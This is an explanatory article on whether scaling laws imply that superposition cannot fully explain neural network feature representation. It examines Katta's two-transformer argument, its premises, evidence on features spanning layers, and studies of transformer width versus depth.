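# Do scaling laws show that superposition cannot fully explain how neural networks represent features?

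## Features, superposition and scaling laws

A neural network turns each input into lists of numbers, called activations, and computes its output from them. Interpretability researchers try to work out what those numbers represent. According to the influential superposition hypothesis, a network stores more properties of its input, called features, than it has numbers, by having features share them. Scaling laws are formulas, fitted to the results of many training runs, that relate a language model's prediction error to its size and the amount of text it was trained on. In a short theoretical note, *On Implications of Scaling Laws on Feature Superposition*, Katta (2024) argued from these laws that superposition cannot fully explain how networks represent features if equally good models also learn the same features.

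### The size and shape of a transformer

The language models discussed here are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns each token a vector of d numbers, its embedding. A stack of ℓ layers then transforms these vectors. The number d is the model's width, ℓ is its depth, and d/ℓ is its aspect ratio. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens' vectors, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token's vector separately.

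Each part takes its input from the vector through one linear map and adds its output back through another, so at any depth the vector is the sum of the original embedding and everything that earlier layers have added. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running total the residual stream. Its width ranges from hundreds of dimensions in small models to tens of thousands in large ones. The feed-forward part of a single layer typically has four times as many internal units as the stream has dimensions, so halfway up a 50-layer model, about 100 units have added to the stream for each of its dimensions. This is one reason to expect features to share dimensions.

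A model's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and nearly all of them are entries in the layers' matrices. In a layer of standard proportions, the attention part has four matrices of size d × d: three prepare the information that tokens exchange and the fourth carries the result back to the stream. That makes 4d² parameters. The feed-forward part has one matrix from d dimensions up to 4d and one back down, which makes 8d². Over ℓ layers the total is

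N ≈ 12d²ℓ.

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) uses this count for the size of a model. It omits some small terms and the embedding table, which holds one vector for every entry in the vocabulary. For a model with 48 layers and a width of 1,600, the formula gives about 1.47 billion parameters, and embeddings for a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens would add another 80 million. The count grows with the square of the width but only in proportion to the depth, so doubling the width adds as many parameters as quadrupling the depth. A wide, shallow model and a narrow, deep one can therefore have the same N.

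### Features as directions

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, such as "this text is in French", but there is no generally accepted formal definition. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) consider three definitions in *Toy Models of Superposition*, the paper that gave the superposition hypothesis its present form. The first is any function of the input, but this would make an arbitrary mixture of "cat" and "car" as much a feature as "cat". The second is any property that people can understand, but this would exclude properties that a network might find before people do, such as an unknown regularity in chemistry. They lean towards the third, a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a single neuron, though they admit that this is slightly circular. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) define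 a feature as a function that assigns a number to each text, whether or not any model represents it. The vagueness matters here because an argument that counts features can be wrong about what counts as a feature.

However one settles that, the usual hypothesis about how a layer holds its features is linear representation. Each feature i has a direction w_i in the d-dimensional space of activations, and the activation vector h is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by the value x_i of its feature on the input at hand:

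h = x_1w_1 + x_2w_2 + … + x_nw_n.

Only this last step is linear. Whether a text is in French is a complicated function of its letters, and the network may need many layers to compute it. The best-known evidence for linear representation comes from word vectors, where subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a result close to the vector for "queen".

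Linear accessibility concerns the way back, from the activation vector to the features. It holds if each feature has a fixed probe vector b_i whose inner product with h gives x_i, at least approximately. Elhage and colleagues list this as a benefit that comes with linear representation, and it is a real benefit, since a neuron in the next layer begins by taking just such an inner product. Garg and colleagues show that the two properties can come apart. Applying the probe b_i to h gives

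⟨b_i, h⟩ = x_i⟨b_i, w_i⟩ + the sum over all other features j of x_j⟨b_i, w_j⟩.

The second part is interference, the error that other active features cause in the reading of feature i. Overlapping directions do not always produce it. If "cat" and "happy" have overlapping directions in a plane, both can still be read without error by choosing a probe for each that is perpendicular to the direction of the other. This cannot be done for every feature when there are more features than dimensions, because the n × n table of inner products between probes and directions then has rank at most d, so it cannot have ones on the diagonal and zeros everywhere else.

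### The superposition hypothesis

A space of d dimensions can hold only d mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with d. The superposition hypothesis, as Elhage and colleagues put it, is that networks represent more features than they have dimensions by giving the features nearly perpendicular directions, which causes some interference. The benefit outweighs the interference when features are sparse, meaning that each is non-zero on only a small fraction p of inputs. Sparse features are seldom active together, so they seldom interfere, and the network's non-linear functions can filter out much of the small noise that remains. Under this hypothesis, a trained network is "noisily simulating larger, highly sparse networks".

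The evidence in "Toy Models of Superposition" comes from very small networks trained on artificial data. In one experiment, a network learned to compress five features of unequal importance into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When the features were dense, the network represented only the two most important, each in its own dimension. When each feature was absent from 80% of inputs, it represented four, arranged in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five, arranged as the corners of a pentagon.

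Superposition in this sense is more specific than the common observation that single neurons respond to several unrelated things. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with two features on two perpendicular axes. If both features are rotated by 45 degrees, every neuron responds to both, but the features' directions are still perpendicular and don't overlap.

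### Two features in one dimension

The survey also works through the smallest possible case, a single pair of opposite directions. Suppose two independent features, f₁ and f₂, each equal 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. The layer has one dimension and stores the difference h = f₁ − f₂, so the first feature has the direction +1 and the second the direction −1. Then h is +1 if only the first feature is active, −1 if only the second is, and 0 if neither is active or if both are active and cancel.

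Now read the features back with a ReLU, the function that leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. Take ReLU(h) as the estimate of f₁ and ReLU(−h) as the estimate of f₂. Both estimates are right in the first three cases and wrong in the fourth, which occurs with probability p². The mean squared error for each feature is therefore p², and since the variance of each feature is p(1 − p), the share of variance that the readout explains is

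1 − p²/[p(1 − p)] = 1 − p/(1 − p).

This approaches 1 as p falls.

A linear readout must estimate f₁ with a straight line in h. The share of variance that the best line explains is the squared correlation between f₁ and h. Their covariance is p(1 − p) and the variance of h is 2p(1 − p), so the squared correlation is [p(1 − p)]² divided by 2[p(1 − p)]², which is 1/2 for any p. The best line is p + h/2. For rare features, it gives about 1/2 when f₁ is active alone and about −1/2 when f₂ is active alone, but the correct values are 1 and 0. Any line steep enough to respond properly to f₁ will also respond to f₂, with the wrong sign.

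| Activation probability p | Variance explained, ReLU readout | Variance explained, best linear readout |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 1/3 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.89 | 0.50 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.50 |

Sharing the dimension is also better than using it for one feature if the features are rare enough. A layer that stored f₁ exactly and always output 0 for f₂ would have a total error of p. The shared code has an error of 2p², which is lower when p is below 1/2. If the layer instead output the average value of f₂, its error would be p(1 − p), and sharing would be better only when p is below 1/3.

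With a ReLU readout and small p, this one dimension holds two features. If a linear readout must explain, say, 90% of the variance, the dimension does not hold both, however rare they are. A count of features per dimension therefore means little without a stated readout, sparsity and tolerable error. As Shi and colleagues point out, a poor score from a linear probe does not show that a feature is absent.

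### The claim in dispute

The superposition hypothesis is easily confused with a stronger claim about features. In *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*, Lewis Smith distinguishes two versions of the idea that features are directions. The weak version is that some or many of the features networks use are directions in activation space, which he considers well supported. The strong version is that all or the vast majority are, which he calls "much more speculative", because finding many linear features is little evidence about whether networks also use other kinds.

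Katta argues against a version of the strong reading, the claim that sparse features, linearly represented across a layer, are "a complete theory of feature representation". Elhage and colleagues did not claim as much. They say non-linear representations are probably inefficient for neural networks, but they offer this as an intuition, and they write of their toy results that it is "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". A successful argument against completeness would therefore not refute their hypothesis, because networks could store a great many features in superposition and still do something else.

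### Two scaling laws

Scaling laws predict a model's loss, L. For a language model, L is the average of −ln q over all tokens in a test text, where q is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. It is measured in nats, and lower is better. *Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (2025) describes a scaling law as a relationship between this loss, the number of parameters N and the number of training tokens D, with the architecture and everything else held constant. It adds that the law's form and coefficients may change with the type of architecture and the range of sizes.

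The formula of Kaplan and colleagues is

L(N,D) = [(N_c/N)^(α_N/α_D) + D_c/D]^α_D.

Here N is the number of non-embedding parameters, which is approximately 12d²ℓ. The exponents α_N and α_D determine how quickly the loss falls as parameters and data grow, and the constants N_c and D_c set the scale. With unlimited data the second term vanishes and the formula reduces to (N_c/N)^α_N, while with an unlimited model it reduces to (D_c/D)^α_D. "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" (2020) fitted these two curves to models of at most 1.5 billion parameters and obtained α_N ≈ 0.076, α_D ≈ 0.095, N_c ≈ 8.8 × 10¹³ and D_c ≈ 5.4 × 10¹³. On those figures, doubling the parameters when data are plentiful cuts the loss by about 5%. The lowest loss a model with 1.5 billion parameters can reach is about 2.3 nats, which corresponds to a typical probability of one in ten for the right token. According to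 the paper, N_c and D_c have no fundamental meaning because they depend on the vocabulary and tokenization.

Taken literally, this formula lets the loss fall to zero, which cannot happen, because nobody can predict text perfectly. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, built a floor into theirs:

L(N,D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

E is the loss of an ideal predictor, which comes from the unpredictability of text itself. A/N^α is the further loss of a perfectly trained transformer with only N parameters, and B/D^β is the further loss from training for a limited time on a limited sample. The last two terms make up the reducible loss. A and B are fitted constants that set the size of these terms, and the exponents α and β determine how fast they shrink as N and D grow. N includes the embeddings here, unlike in Kaplan and colleagues' count, a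 difference that Pearce and Song explain in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024). It matters little for large models, where the embeddings are a small part of the total.

They fitted the formula to more than 400 models, and the constants they published became standard. Two years later Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from the colours of the dots in a published figure and fitted the same formula again. The results differed:

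| | E | A | α | B | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, 2022 | 1.69 | 406.4 | 0.34 | 410.7 | 0.28 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024 | 1.82 | 482.0 | 0.35 | 2085.4 | 0.37 |

The original fitting procedure had stopped too early, as one of its lead authors later confirmed, and rounding β to two decimals had made the published fit even less accurate. The correction matters for inferring what a model has learned from its loss. Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Their unrounded constants put its reducible loss at about 0.23 nats, while the refit puts it at about 0.16, so nearly a third of the loss that had seemed reducible is irreducible under the refit.

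Even with better constants, the formula is a description of the runs used to fit it. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that the formula fits the original data well but predicts the loss of larger runs less accurately the further their compute exceeds that of the fitted runs.

Neither formula contains the number of features n, the activation probability p or any measure of interference. Width and depth enter only through their combined effect on N, so the formulas give the same loss for two transformers with the same N and D but different shapes. They also don't describe what either transformer has stored. Drawing a conclusion about superposition from these formulas requires at least two more assumptions: that models with the same loss have learned the same features, and that a layer of width d can hold only a limited number of features.

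## The argument from two transformers of different shape

Katta makes both assumptions and applies them to two imaginary transformers. Model A has width d and ℓ layers. Model B is twice as wide but has a quarter as many layers. Since the parameter count grows with the square of the width, B has 12(2d)²(ℓ/4) = 12d²ℓ parameters, the same number as A. Both models train on the same data. Kaplan and colleagues found that, at a fixed parameter count, the loss changes by only a few percent over a wide range of shapes, so Katta treats the two losses as equal. If equally good models learn the same features (feature universality), then A and B have learned the same F features.

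The two models have different amounts of room for those features. Over all its layers, A has dℓ dimensions (Katta calls them neurons), while B has 2d × ℓ/4 = dℓ/2. Katta divides the features evenly among the layers, with this result:

| | Model A | Model B | B relative to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Width | d | 2d | 2 |
| Layers | ℓ | ℓ/4 | 1/4 |
| Aspect ratio | d/ℓ | 8d/ℓ | 8 |
| Parameters | 12d²ℓ | 12d²ℓ | 1 |
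| Dimensions in all layers | dℓ | dℓ/2 | 1/2 |
| Features learned | F | F | 1 |
| Features per layer | F/ℓ | 4F/ℓ | 4 |
| Features per dimension | F/(dℓ) | 2F/(dℓ) | 2 |

For example, let A have 48 layers and a width of 1,600, and let B have 12 layers and a width of 3,200. Each has about 1.47 billion parameters. If each has learned a million features, A must store about 20,800 per layer, or 13 per dimension, and B must store about 83,300 per layer, or 26 per dimension.

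Katta illustrates this with a solid cylinder of radius d and height ℓ, but warns that the analogy is not rigorous and leaves out sparsity. The cylinder's volume, proportional to d²ℓ, represents the parameters, and its curved surface area, proportional to dℓ, represents the dimensions that can hold features. Doubling the radius and quartering the height leaves the volume unchanged but halves the curved surface area. Katta sees the core of the problem as this mismatch between a model's capacity to compute, which depends on its parameters, and its capacity to represent, which depends on its neurons.

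### From denser packing to a contradiction

Packing twice as many features into each dimension is not yet a contradiction, since superposition allows dense packing if the features are sparse enough. To say how sparse, Katta takes a bound from Elhage and colleagues, who had it from compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering a sparse signal from fewer measurements than it has entries. A layer that stores n features, each active on a fraction p of inputs, needs a width of at least

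d ≥ C·n·p·log(1/p),

where C is a constant that the bound leaves open. Dividing by d and rearranging gives the largest number of features per dimension:

n/d ≤ 1/[C·p·log(1/p)].

For any p below about 0.37, this limit rises as p falls. As an illustration, with C = 1 and natural logarithms, the limit is about 21.7 features per dimension when each feature is active on 1% of inputs (p = 0.01). To double the limit, p must fall to about 0.0042, which makes each feature about 2.4 times as rare. A different C would change the 21.7 but not the 0.0042, because C cancels in the ratio of the two limits.

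In the example with a million features and p = 0.01, model A is within the limit, at 13 features per dimension, and model B is over it, at 26. B could only hold its features if they were sparser than A's. But how often a feature occurs depends on the data. If one text in a hundred is in French, then "this text is in French" is active on 1% of texts in either model. So if the two models have the same features, B's cannot be sparser. Katta concludes that either universality or the completeness of superposition must be rejected.

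Katta defines the degree of superposition as n/d = 1/[p·log p], in the present symbols. This formula differs from the bound in two ways. It drops a minus sign, a harmless slip that makes the density negative. It also turns an inequality into an equation, which matters a great deal because it treats the most that a layer can hold as the amount it does hold. With half a million features instead of a million, A would have 6.5 per dimension and B would have 13. B would still be twice as dense, but both would be well below the limit of 21.7, so the bound would not force either to change.

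### What the argument takes for granted

The contradiction depends on four premises that Katta does not defend at any length:

1. At a fixed number of parameters, loss is indifferent to shape.
2. Models with equal loss on the same data have the same features.
3. Layers are packed to the limit.
4. Each feature sits in one layer only.

Katta explicitly states the premises about shape and about equal loss, and cites a source for each. The other two premises are implicit in the formulas. Katta assumes one by treating the bound as an equation and the other, in the table, by dividing F by the number of layers.

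Katta also posted the argument on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers discuss their work, under the title *Scaling Laws and Superposition* (2024). One reader pointed out that the question might not matter in practice if layers are so wide that a model runs out of meaningful features long before it runs out of space. Katta called this a great point and replied that the default assumption had been that models operate near the upper limit, though without any evidence from real models either way. This concession matters because the argument needs A to be more than half full. Otherwise, B can hold the same features at twice the density. Nobody can check whether A is that full from the bound alone, because C and F are both unknown.

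The same reader doubted the strongest form of universality, because networks trained on a task as simple as modular addition (adding numbers that wrap around, like hours on a clock) can learn more than one algorithm with minimal loss. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) later disputed that example in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*. They argue that the seemingly different solutions are versions of one abstract algorithm, and that earlier researchers mistook neuron-level variation for a difference in method. This helps Katta only a little, because Katta needs the two models to share features, and models that share an abstract algorithm can still have different features.

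Katta and the reader also discussed how to count features. The main tool for finding them is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network trained to rewrite activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Katta had hoped that knowing how full the layers are would help choose the dictionary's size. The reader answered that the right size is an open question, since dictionaries of different sizes all work and a larger one splits features that a smaller one merges.

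The reader also explained how an SAE might split features that really are separate. Suppose A and B are independent properties, each true of 10% of inputs. A dictionary with one entry for each has an average of 0.2 entries active per input. A dictionary with three entries, for "both", "only A" and "only B", has an average of 0.19. If the training rewards having few active entries, it favours the three. This matters for Katta's argument because each of the three entries is also active less often than the original two, with probabilities of 0.01, 0.09 and 0.09. The data determine how sparse a feature is only once the features have been defined. Two models could hold the same information but divide it up differently, and the one with the finer division would have sparser features. Universality would then be false, but in a much milder way than if the two models had learned different things about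 the world.

The reader also doubted Katta's remark that scaling laws are "not mere empirical observations". The note supports this remark with OpenAI's success in predicting GPT-4's final loss early in training. That prediction extrapolated the loss to a larger training run, which has little bearing on whether the loss depends on the model's shape.

### Features that occupy several layers

The argument depends heavily on the premise that each feature sits in one layer, as a calculation that is not in Katta's note shows. Suppose that each layer has F/ℓ^β features instead of F/ℓ, where β sets how quickly the number per layer falls as a model with a given F gets deeper. B has a quarter of A's layers, so it has 4^β times as many features in each layer. Since its layers are twice as wide, its density is 4^β/2 times A's.

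| β | Layers that a feature occupies in B, relative to A | Features per layer in B, relative to A | Features per dimension in B, relative to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| 1/2 | 1/2 | 2 | 1 |
| 0 | 1/4 | 1 | 1/2 |

At β = 1, we get Katta's result. At β = 1/2, the two models are equally dense and the contradiction disappears. At β = 0, where every feature occupies the same fraction of the layers in both models, B is half as dense as A, so the narrower model is now the more crowded one. More generally, if B is s times as wide as A and has 1/s² as many layers, its density relative to A is s^(2β−1), so the break-even point is β = 1/2 for any s.

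Features that persist from one layer to the next would remove the difference in density only if they lasted for more layers in the deeper model. If every feature lasted for exactly five layers in both models, every layer would hold five times as many features as Katta supposes, but B would still be twice as dense as A.

There is some reason to expect that they do. The residual stream is a running sum, so what one layer writes into it stays there until a later layer cancels it. Suppose layers add new features at an even rate and never remove any. The last layer then holds all F features in both models, in d dimensions in A and 2d dimensions in B. An average layer in either model holds about half of them, which is the case of β = 0. If layers had to be exactly full, as Katta's equation requires, this would again be a contradiction, with the roles of A and B exchanged. There is no contradiction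 if the bound is only an upper limit, because anything that fits into A also fits into B.

### How long features last

Real models remove and change features, so whether features persist across layers is an empirical question. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic studied it most directly in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (2024). They trained a crosscoder, a variant of the SAE with a single dictionary for many layers. Each dictionary entry has one activation value per token but a separate direction at every layer, so it can track a feature even if the feature's direction changes between layers.

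They applied it to the residual stream of an 18-layer model and compared it with 18 separate SAEs. With the same total number of dictionary entries, the crosscoder did substantially better, which means the layers share a lot of redundant structure. Most entries were strongest at one layer and weaker before and after it, but the decline was often gradual, and many entries remained substantial at most or even all layers. Their directions were much more stable than chance but still drifted considerably, so later layers do not just pass features along unchanged. The team asked readers to treat these results as preliminary, like a talk at a lab meeting.

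The drift is unimportant for Katta's purposes, because a feature that turns to a new direction still takes up room at every layer where it is present. But it does matter whether the size of an entry's direction at a layer is good evidence that the feature is there, and more recent work casts doubt on this. In *fmxcoders*, Demou, Koromilas and colleagues (2026) trained crosscoders on eight locations in the middle layers of four language models. They then zeroed the crosscoder's input from one layer at a time and measured how much each entry's activation changed. On a scale from 1 (the entry depends on a single layer) to 8 (it depends on all of them equally), the average for Pythia-410M was about 2, whereas the sizes of the directions had suggested more than 7.

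A crosscoder can detect a feature that is present at all eight layers by reading only one of them, and nothing in its usual training pushes it to read more, so this result does not show that features are present at only two layers. Demou and colleagues therefore built a variant that ties the layers' weights together and hides some layers at random during training. Its average score was roughly double that of the usual crosscoder. In another model, Gemma 2 2B, some of its entries scored close to 7, including one for US states and cities and one for verbs of advocacy, while entries for digits and closing brackets scored 1. At least some features can evidently be read from most of the eight layers, and those tend to be the more meaningful ones. These results come from a single training run per variant.

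Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024) report evidence that looks more favourable to Katta in *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*. They trained one ordinary SAE on the residual stream at every layer, treating each layer's vector as a separate example. They expected its entries to switch on at some layer and stay on, but for any given token an entry was usually active at just one layer, and that layer varied from token to token. Over 10 million tokens, an average entry's activity was spread widely over the layers, and its variance was between 54% and 88% of the variance for all entries together. On a single token, its variance was only about 1% to 10% of its variance over all tokens.

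An SAE of this kind can track a feature only while its direction stays the same. When the direction drifts, a different entry becomes active, so a lasting feature looks like a series of short ones. Lawson and colleagues tried to correct for this by first mapping each layer's activations closer to the final layer's representation. Activity on single tokens became somewhat more spread out, but the overall pattern remained, so drift may not be the whole explanation. If the same feature really appears at layer 3 on one token and at layer 9 on another, both layers need a direction for it, although it is active less often at each layer than in the data as a whole. The p in the packing bound would then depend on the model as well as on the data.

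Two studies of Google's Gemma 2 followed features from layer to layer by comparing the dictionaries of separately trained SAEs. In *Mechanistic Permutability*, Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov (2024) paired entries from neighbouring layers by how similar their weights were, then had a language model judge whether the descriptions of each pair meant the same thing. Almost none did in the first layers, but more did after the tenth. Balagansky and colleagues attribute the early failures mainly to the SAEs, which differ considerably in how many entries they activate at those layers.

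Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues (2025), in *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models*, looked for the source of each active feature in the 2-billion-parameter version of the model. They checked whether its closest match in the previous layer's stream was also active, and did the same for the outputs of the layer's attention and feed-forward parts. The source was often unclear up to about layer 5. After layer 18 of 26, fewer new features appeared and most features came from earlier layers. The link seems at least partly causal, because deleting the closest match switched the later feature off much more reliably than deleting one picked at random from the five closest.

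*The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (2026) uses a coarser measure that does not depend on dictionaries. It estimates how many statistically distinguishable states the residual stream passes through. In models with 7 billion parameters or more, this number is below 5% of the number of layers. According to the paper, the number is low because the layers' updates are strongly correlated, and it should not be taken as evidence that the other layers do nothing. Such correlation is hard to reconcile with the idea that every layer holds its own separate set of features.

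Taken literally, the premise of one layer per feature is probably false for many features. It is harder to say whether β is below 1/2, because none of these studies compares models of equal size and different depth. The closest evidence is Lawson and colleagues' finding that the spread of an entry over the layers, relative to the total, broadly increases with model size. Larger models in the family they used mostly have more layers, so this suggests that features occupy at least as large a fraction of the layers in deeper models, which would put β near 0. But these models also differ in width and loss, and the finding holds only for activity added up over many tokens, so it is weak evidence against Katta's β = 1.

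### Katta's two ways out

Katta suggests two directions in which to look for a theory consistent with scaling laws, superposition and universality, but does not claim to have one.

The first is a code whose capacity grows with the square of the width, n = d²·f(p) for some function f of sparsity. Each layer of B could then hold four times as many features as a layer of A, as the table requires, and the whole model's capacity would be proportional to d²ℓ and hence to its parameter count. Katta calls this crude because it would need a completely new compression scheme, even though SAEs and similar methods have extracted interpretable features by assuming ordinary superposition. Katta thinks a more promising candidate would look like superposition to a first approximation. As one sign that something remains to be explained, the note mentions that the features found by these methods still seem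 to respond to several unrelated things when they are only weakly active.

The second suggestion is superposition across layers, in which neurons in several layers jointly represent a feature. Lindsey and colleagues explain that this could happen when a model has more layers than a computation has steps. Two neighbouring layers can then act almost as parallel branches, each helping to produce the same feature. Persistence differs in that one layer produces the feature and the following layers carry it along. Features in Lindsey and colleagues' crosscoder grow gradually, which would fit either account, since one layer could also produce a feature that the next merely amplifies.

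Katta sees that spreading features over layers does not help if capacity remains proportional to the number of neurons, because B has only half as many neurons as A. Katta therefore requires capacity to grow faster than the number of neurons. The suggestion works if this growth applies within groups of a fixed number of layers. If capacity depended only on the total number of neurons, faster growth would widen the gap, and quadratic growth would leave B with a quarter of A's capacity instead of half. If each group has two layers and a capacity equal to the square of its number of neurons, then A has ℓ/2 groups of 2d neurons and B has ℓ/8 groups of 4d neurons. Their total capacities are equal, since (ℓ/2)(2d)² = (ℓ/8)(4d)² = 2d²ℓ. As with the first suggestion, capacity is proportional to the number of parameters. Katta's note does not describe a code that would achieve this.

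## Whether a transformer's shape affects its loss

Katta's first premise is that loss does not depend on shape when the number of parameters is fixed. The evidence comes from Kaplan and colleagues, who in 2020 trained models of different depths and adjusted the width to keep 12d²ℓ constant. The aspect ratio varied by a factor of 40. A model with 6 layers and a width of 4,288 came within 3% of the loss of a model with 48 layers and a width of 1,600. Their aspect ratios, about 715 and 33, are further apart than those of Katta's A and B. The shallow model was slightly smaller, with 1.32 billion parameters against 1.47 billion, but Kaplan and colleagues corrected for this using their fitted curve of loss against size.

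The result depends on leaving the embeddings out of the count. When Kaplan and colleagues included them, the loss seemed to depend strongly on the number of layers. Without them, models of different depths fell on one curve, except for those with fewer than two layers or an extreme ratio of depth to width. This is because the embedding table grows with the width, so if the parameter budget includes it, a wide model has fewer parameters left for its layers. *DepthBench* (2026), a benchmark that compares ways of connecting layers, illustrates the size of this effect. Its main comparison fixes the total at 400 million parameters and covers seven shapes, from 16 layers of width 1,216 to 70 layers of width 640. By the formula 12d²ℓ, the layers have about 284 million parameters in the first shape and 344 million in the last, 21% more.

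A difference of 3% is also larger than it sounds, because loss falls so slowly with size. In the formula of Kaplan and colleagues, loss is proportional to N^−0.076, so a model whose loss is 3% too high needs 1.03^(1/0.076) ≈ 1.48 times as many parameters to make up the difference. Choosing the worse of the two shapes therefore raises the loss as much as removing about a third of the parameters. Most of the loss is also irreducible, and differences in what models have learned can affect only the rest. At this size the formula gives a loss of about 2.3 nats, so 3% is 0.07 nats. If the irreducible part is about 1.8 nats, as in the refit by Besiroglu and colleagues, that is about 14% of the reducible loss, though this is only a rough guide because the refit used different data.

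### Separate terms for width and depth

A more recent proposal gives width and depth a term each. Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, write the loss of a large, well-trained transformer as

L = E + c_w/d + c_ℓ/ℓ + a term for the amount of training data.

Liu and Gore attribute the width term to interference between features in superposition, and the depth term to errors in how the layers transform those features. The coefficients c_w and c_ℓ depend on the data and the architecture, but they hypothesize in their position paper that the exponents do not.

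The best shape for a given N follows from the formula. Substituting ℓ = N/(12d²) turns the two terms into c_w/d + 12c_ℓd²/N. Setting the derivative with respect to d to zero gives

c_w/d = 24c_ℓd²/N = 2c_ℓ/ℓ.

At the best shape, then, the width term is exactly twice the depth term, and the aspect ratio d/ℓ is c_w/(2c_ℓ) for models of any size. The width term is larger because increasing width by a given factor adds more parameters than increasing depth by the same factor.

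Liu and Gore fitted the formula to 235 of the data points that Besiroglu and colleagues recovered from the Chinchilla experiments. They obtained c_w ≈ 381 and c_ℓ ≈ 2.98, which puts the best aspect ratio at about 64. When they let the exponents vary, they got 0.87 ± 0.06 for width and 0.97 ± 0.20 for depth, so the data are consistent with 1/ℓ but don't establish it. A fit to only six models from Pythia, a family of open language models, gave a best ratio of about 37.

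The loss changes slowly near the best shape. According to Liu and Gore, any aspect ratio from about 20 to 180 raises the reducible loss by less than 5%, but their own coefficients give about 7% at either end of that range. In the case they consider, half of the reducible loss comes from limited training data. The other half, the size-related loss c_w/d + c_ℓ/ℓ, therefore rises by about 14%.

They suggest that Kaplan and colleagues found such a small effect because their models were near the optimum, but that cannot be the whole explanation, since a model with 6 layers and an aspect ratio of 715 is nowhere near it. With the Chinchilla coefficients, the size-related loss is 0.59 nats for that model and 0.30 for the one with 48 layers. The gap of 0.29 nats is about four times what Kaplan and colleagues observed. The coefficients come from different data, and the formula is meant for large depths,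 so it probably exaggerates how much having very few layers increases the loss.

### Why loss might fall in proportion to 1/ℓ

*Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues, 2026) gives a separate explanation for the depth term. It considers three ways a transformer could use its layers. Each layer could build on the abstractions of the one before, with syntax first and meaning later. The layers could instead be small steps along a smooth path, which a model with more layers would follow more accurately. Or the layers could all make noisy estimates of much the same correction, and the noise would partly cancel. In this third case, if the errors of ℓ layers are independent, the variance of their average is proportional to 1/ℓ. Close to its minimum, the loss grows with the square of the error, so the excess loss is also proportional to 1/ℓ.

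To find out which of these happens, Liu and colleagues measured the angle by which each layer turns the residual-stream vector. In Pythia-410M, for 99.6% of tokens, the first and last layers turn it by nearly a right angle, while the middle layers turn it by small and similar amounts. The vectors of the remaining tokens stopped changing early, and the ones the team checked were the first tokens of documents. As models got deeper, the average turn in the middle layers shrank roughly in proportion to 1/ℓ. If layers mainly built on each other's abstractions, one would instead expect the vectors of many easy tokens to stop changing early, and a deeper model to repeat the steps of a shallower one before adding its own.

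The choice between a smooth path and averaging is less clear. Successive updates pointed in largely unrelated directions, which is evidence against a smooth path, but Liu and colleagues had no reference value to compare this with. They therefore trained small residual networks to imitate deeper ones. The loss eventually fell as 1/ℓ³ when the deeper network followed a smooth path, and as 1/ℓ when its layers were independent of each other. The exponent fitted to the Chinchilla data was 1.2 ± 0.3, which is much closer to averaging. However, networks learning a smooth path also showed 1/ℓ while their training was incomplete, so language models may be following a smooth path that they have not finished learning.

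Layers that all refine the same estimate presumably need many of the same features, which is another reason to doubt Katta's premise of one layer per feature.

### Disagreement about the best shape

Several experiments contradict a constant best aspect ratio, and one another. Sun, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws*, trained language models of 152 shapes at twelve sizes from 0.3 million to 50 million parameters. The best depth they found was 6 layers at the smallest size, 20 at 10 million parameters and 40 at 50 million. In their fit, the best depth grows as N^0.46 and the best width as N^0.27, where N is the number of parameters, so larger models should be narrower relative to their depth. By the usual formula for parameter count, 40 layers at 50 million parameters means an aspect ratio of about 8, while a ratio of 64 would mean about 10 layers.

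Including depth modestly improved their predictions. When they left out one size at a time and predicted its losses from the others, the typical error was 0.084 using size alone and 0.070 using size and depth. A formula with separate terms for width and depth, loosely similar to Liu and Gore's, had an error of 0.072 but was better at picking good shapes. Sun and colleagues explain why certain shapes do better by how strongly a model amplifies errors. They quantify this with "gradient superposition", which measures how much the output responds to small changes in the input. Among models of the same size, its correlation with loss was at least 0.95 from 10 million parameters upwards, but slightly negative at 1 million and 1.6 million. They say it does not count features, so it cannot show whether the deeper models store more or fewer of them.

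Fahim and Karim (2026) give the opposite advice in *The Depth Delusion*. They trained 30 language models with up to about 7 billion parameters and concluded that width should grow much faster than depth. Near 7 billion parameters, a model with 64 layers and a width of 2,816 had a loss of 2.417, while one with 32 layers and a width of 4,096 had a loss of 2.298. This difference of 0.12 nats is large, and the deeper model's 7% smaller size explains little of it. Liu and Gore's formula gives the two models almost the same loss.

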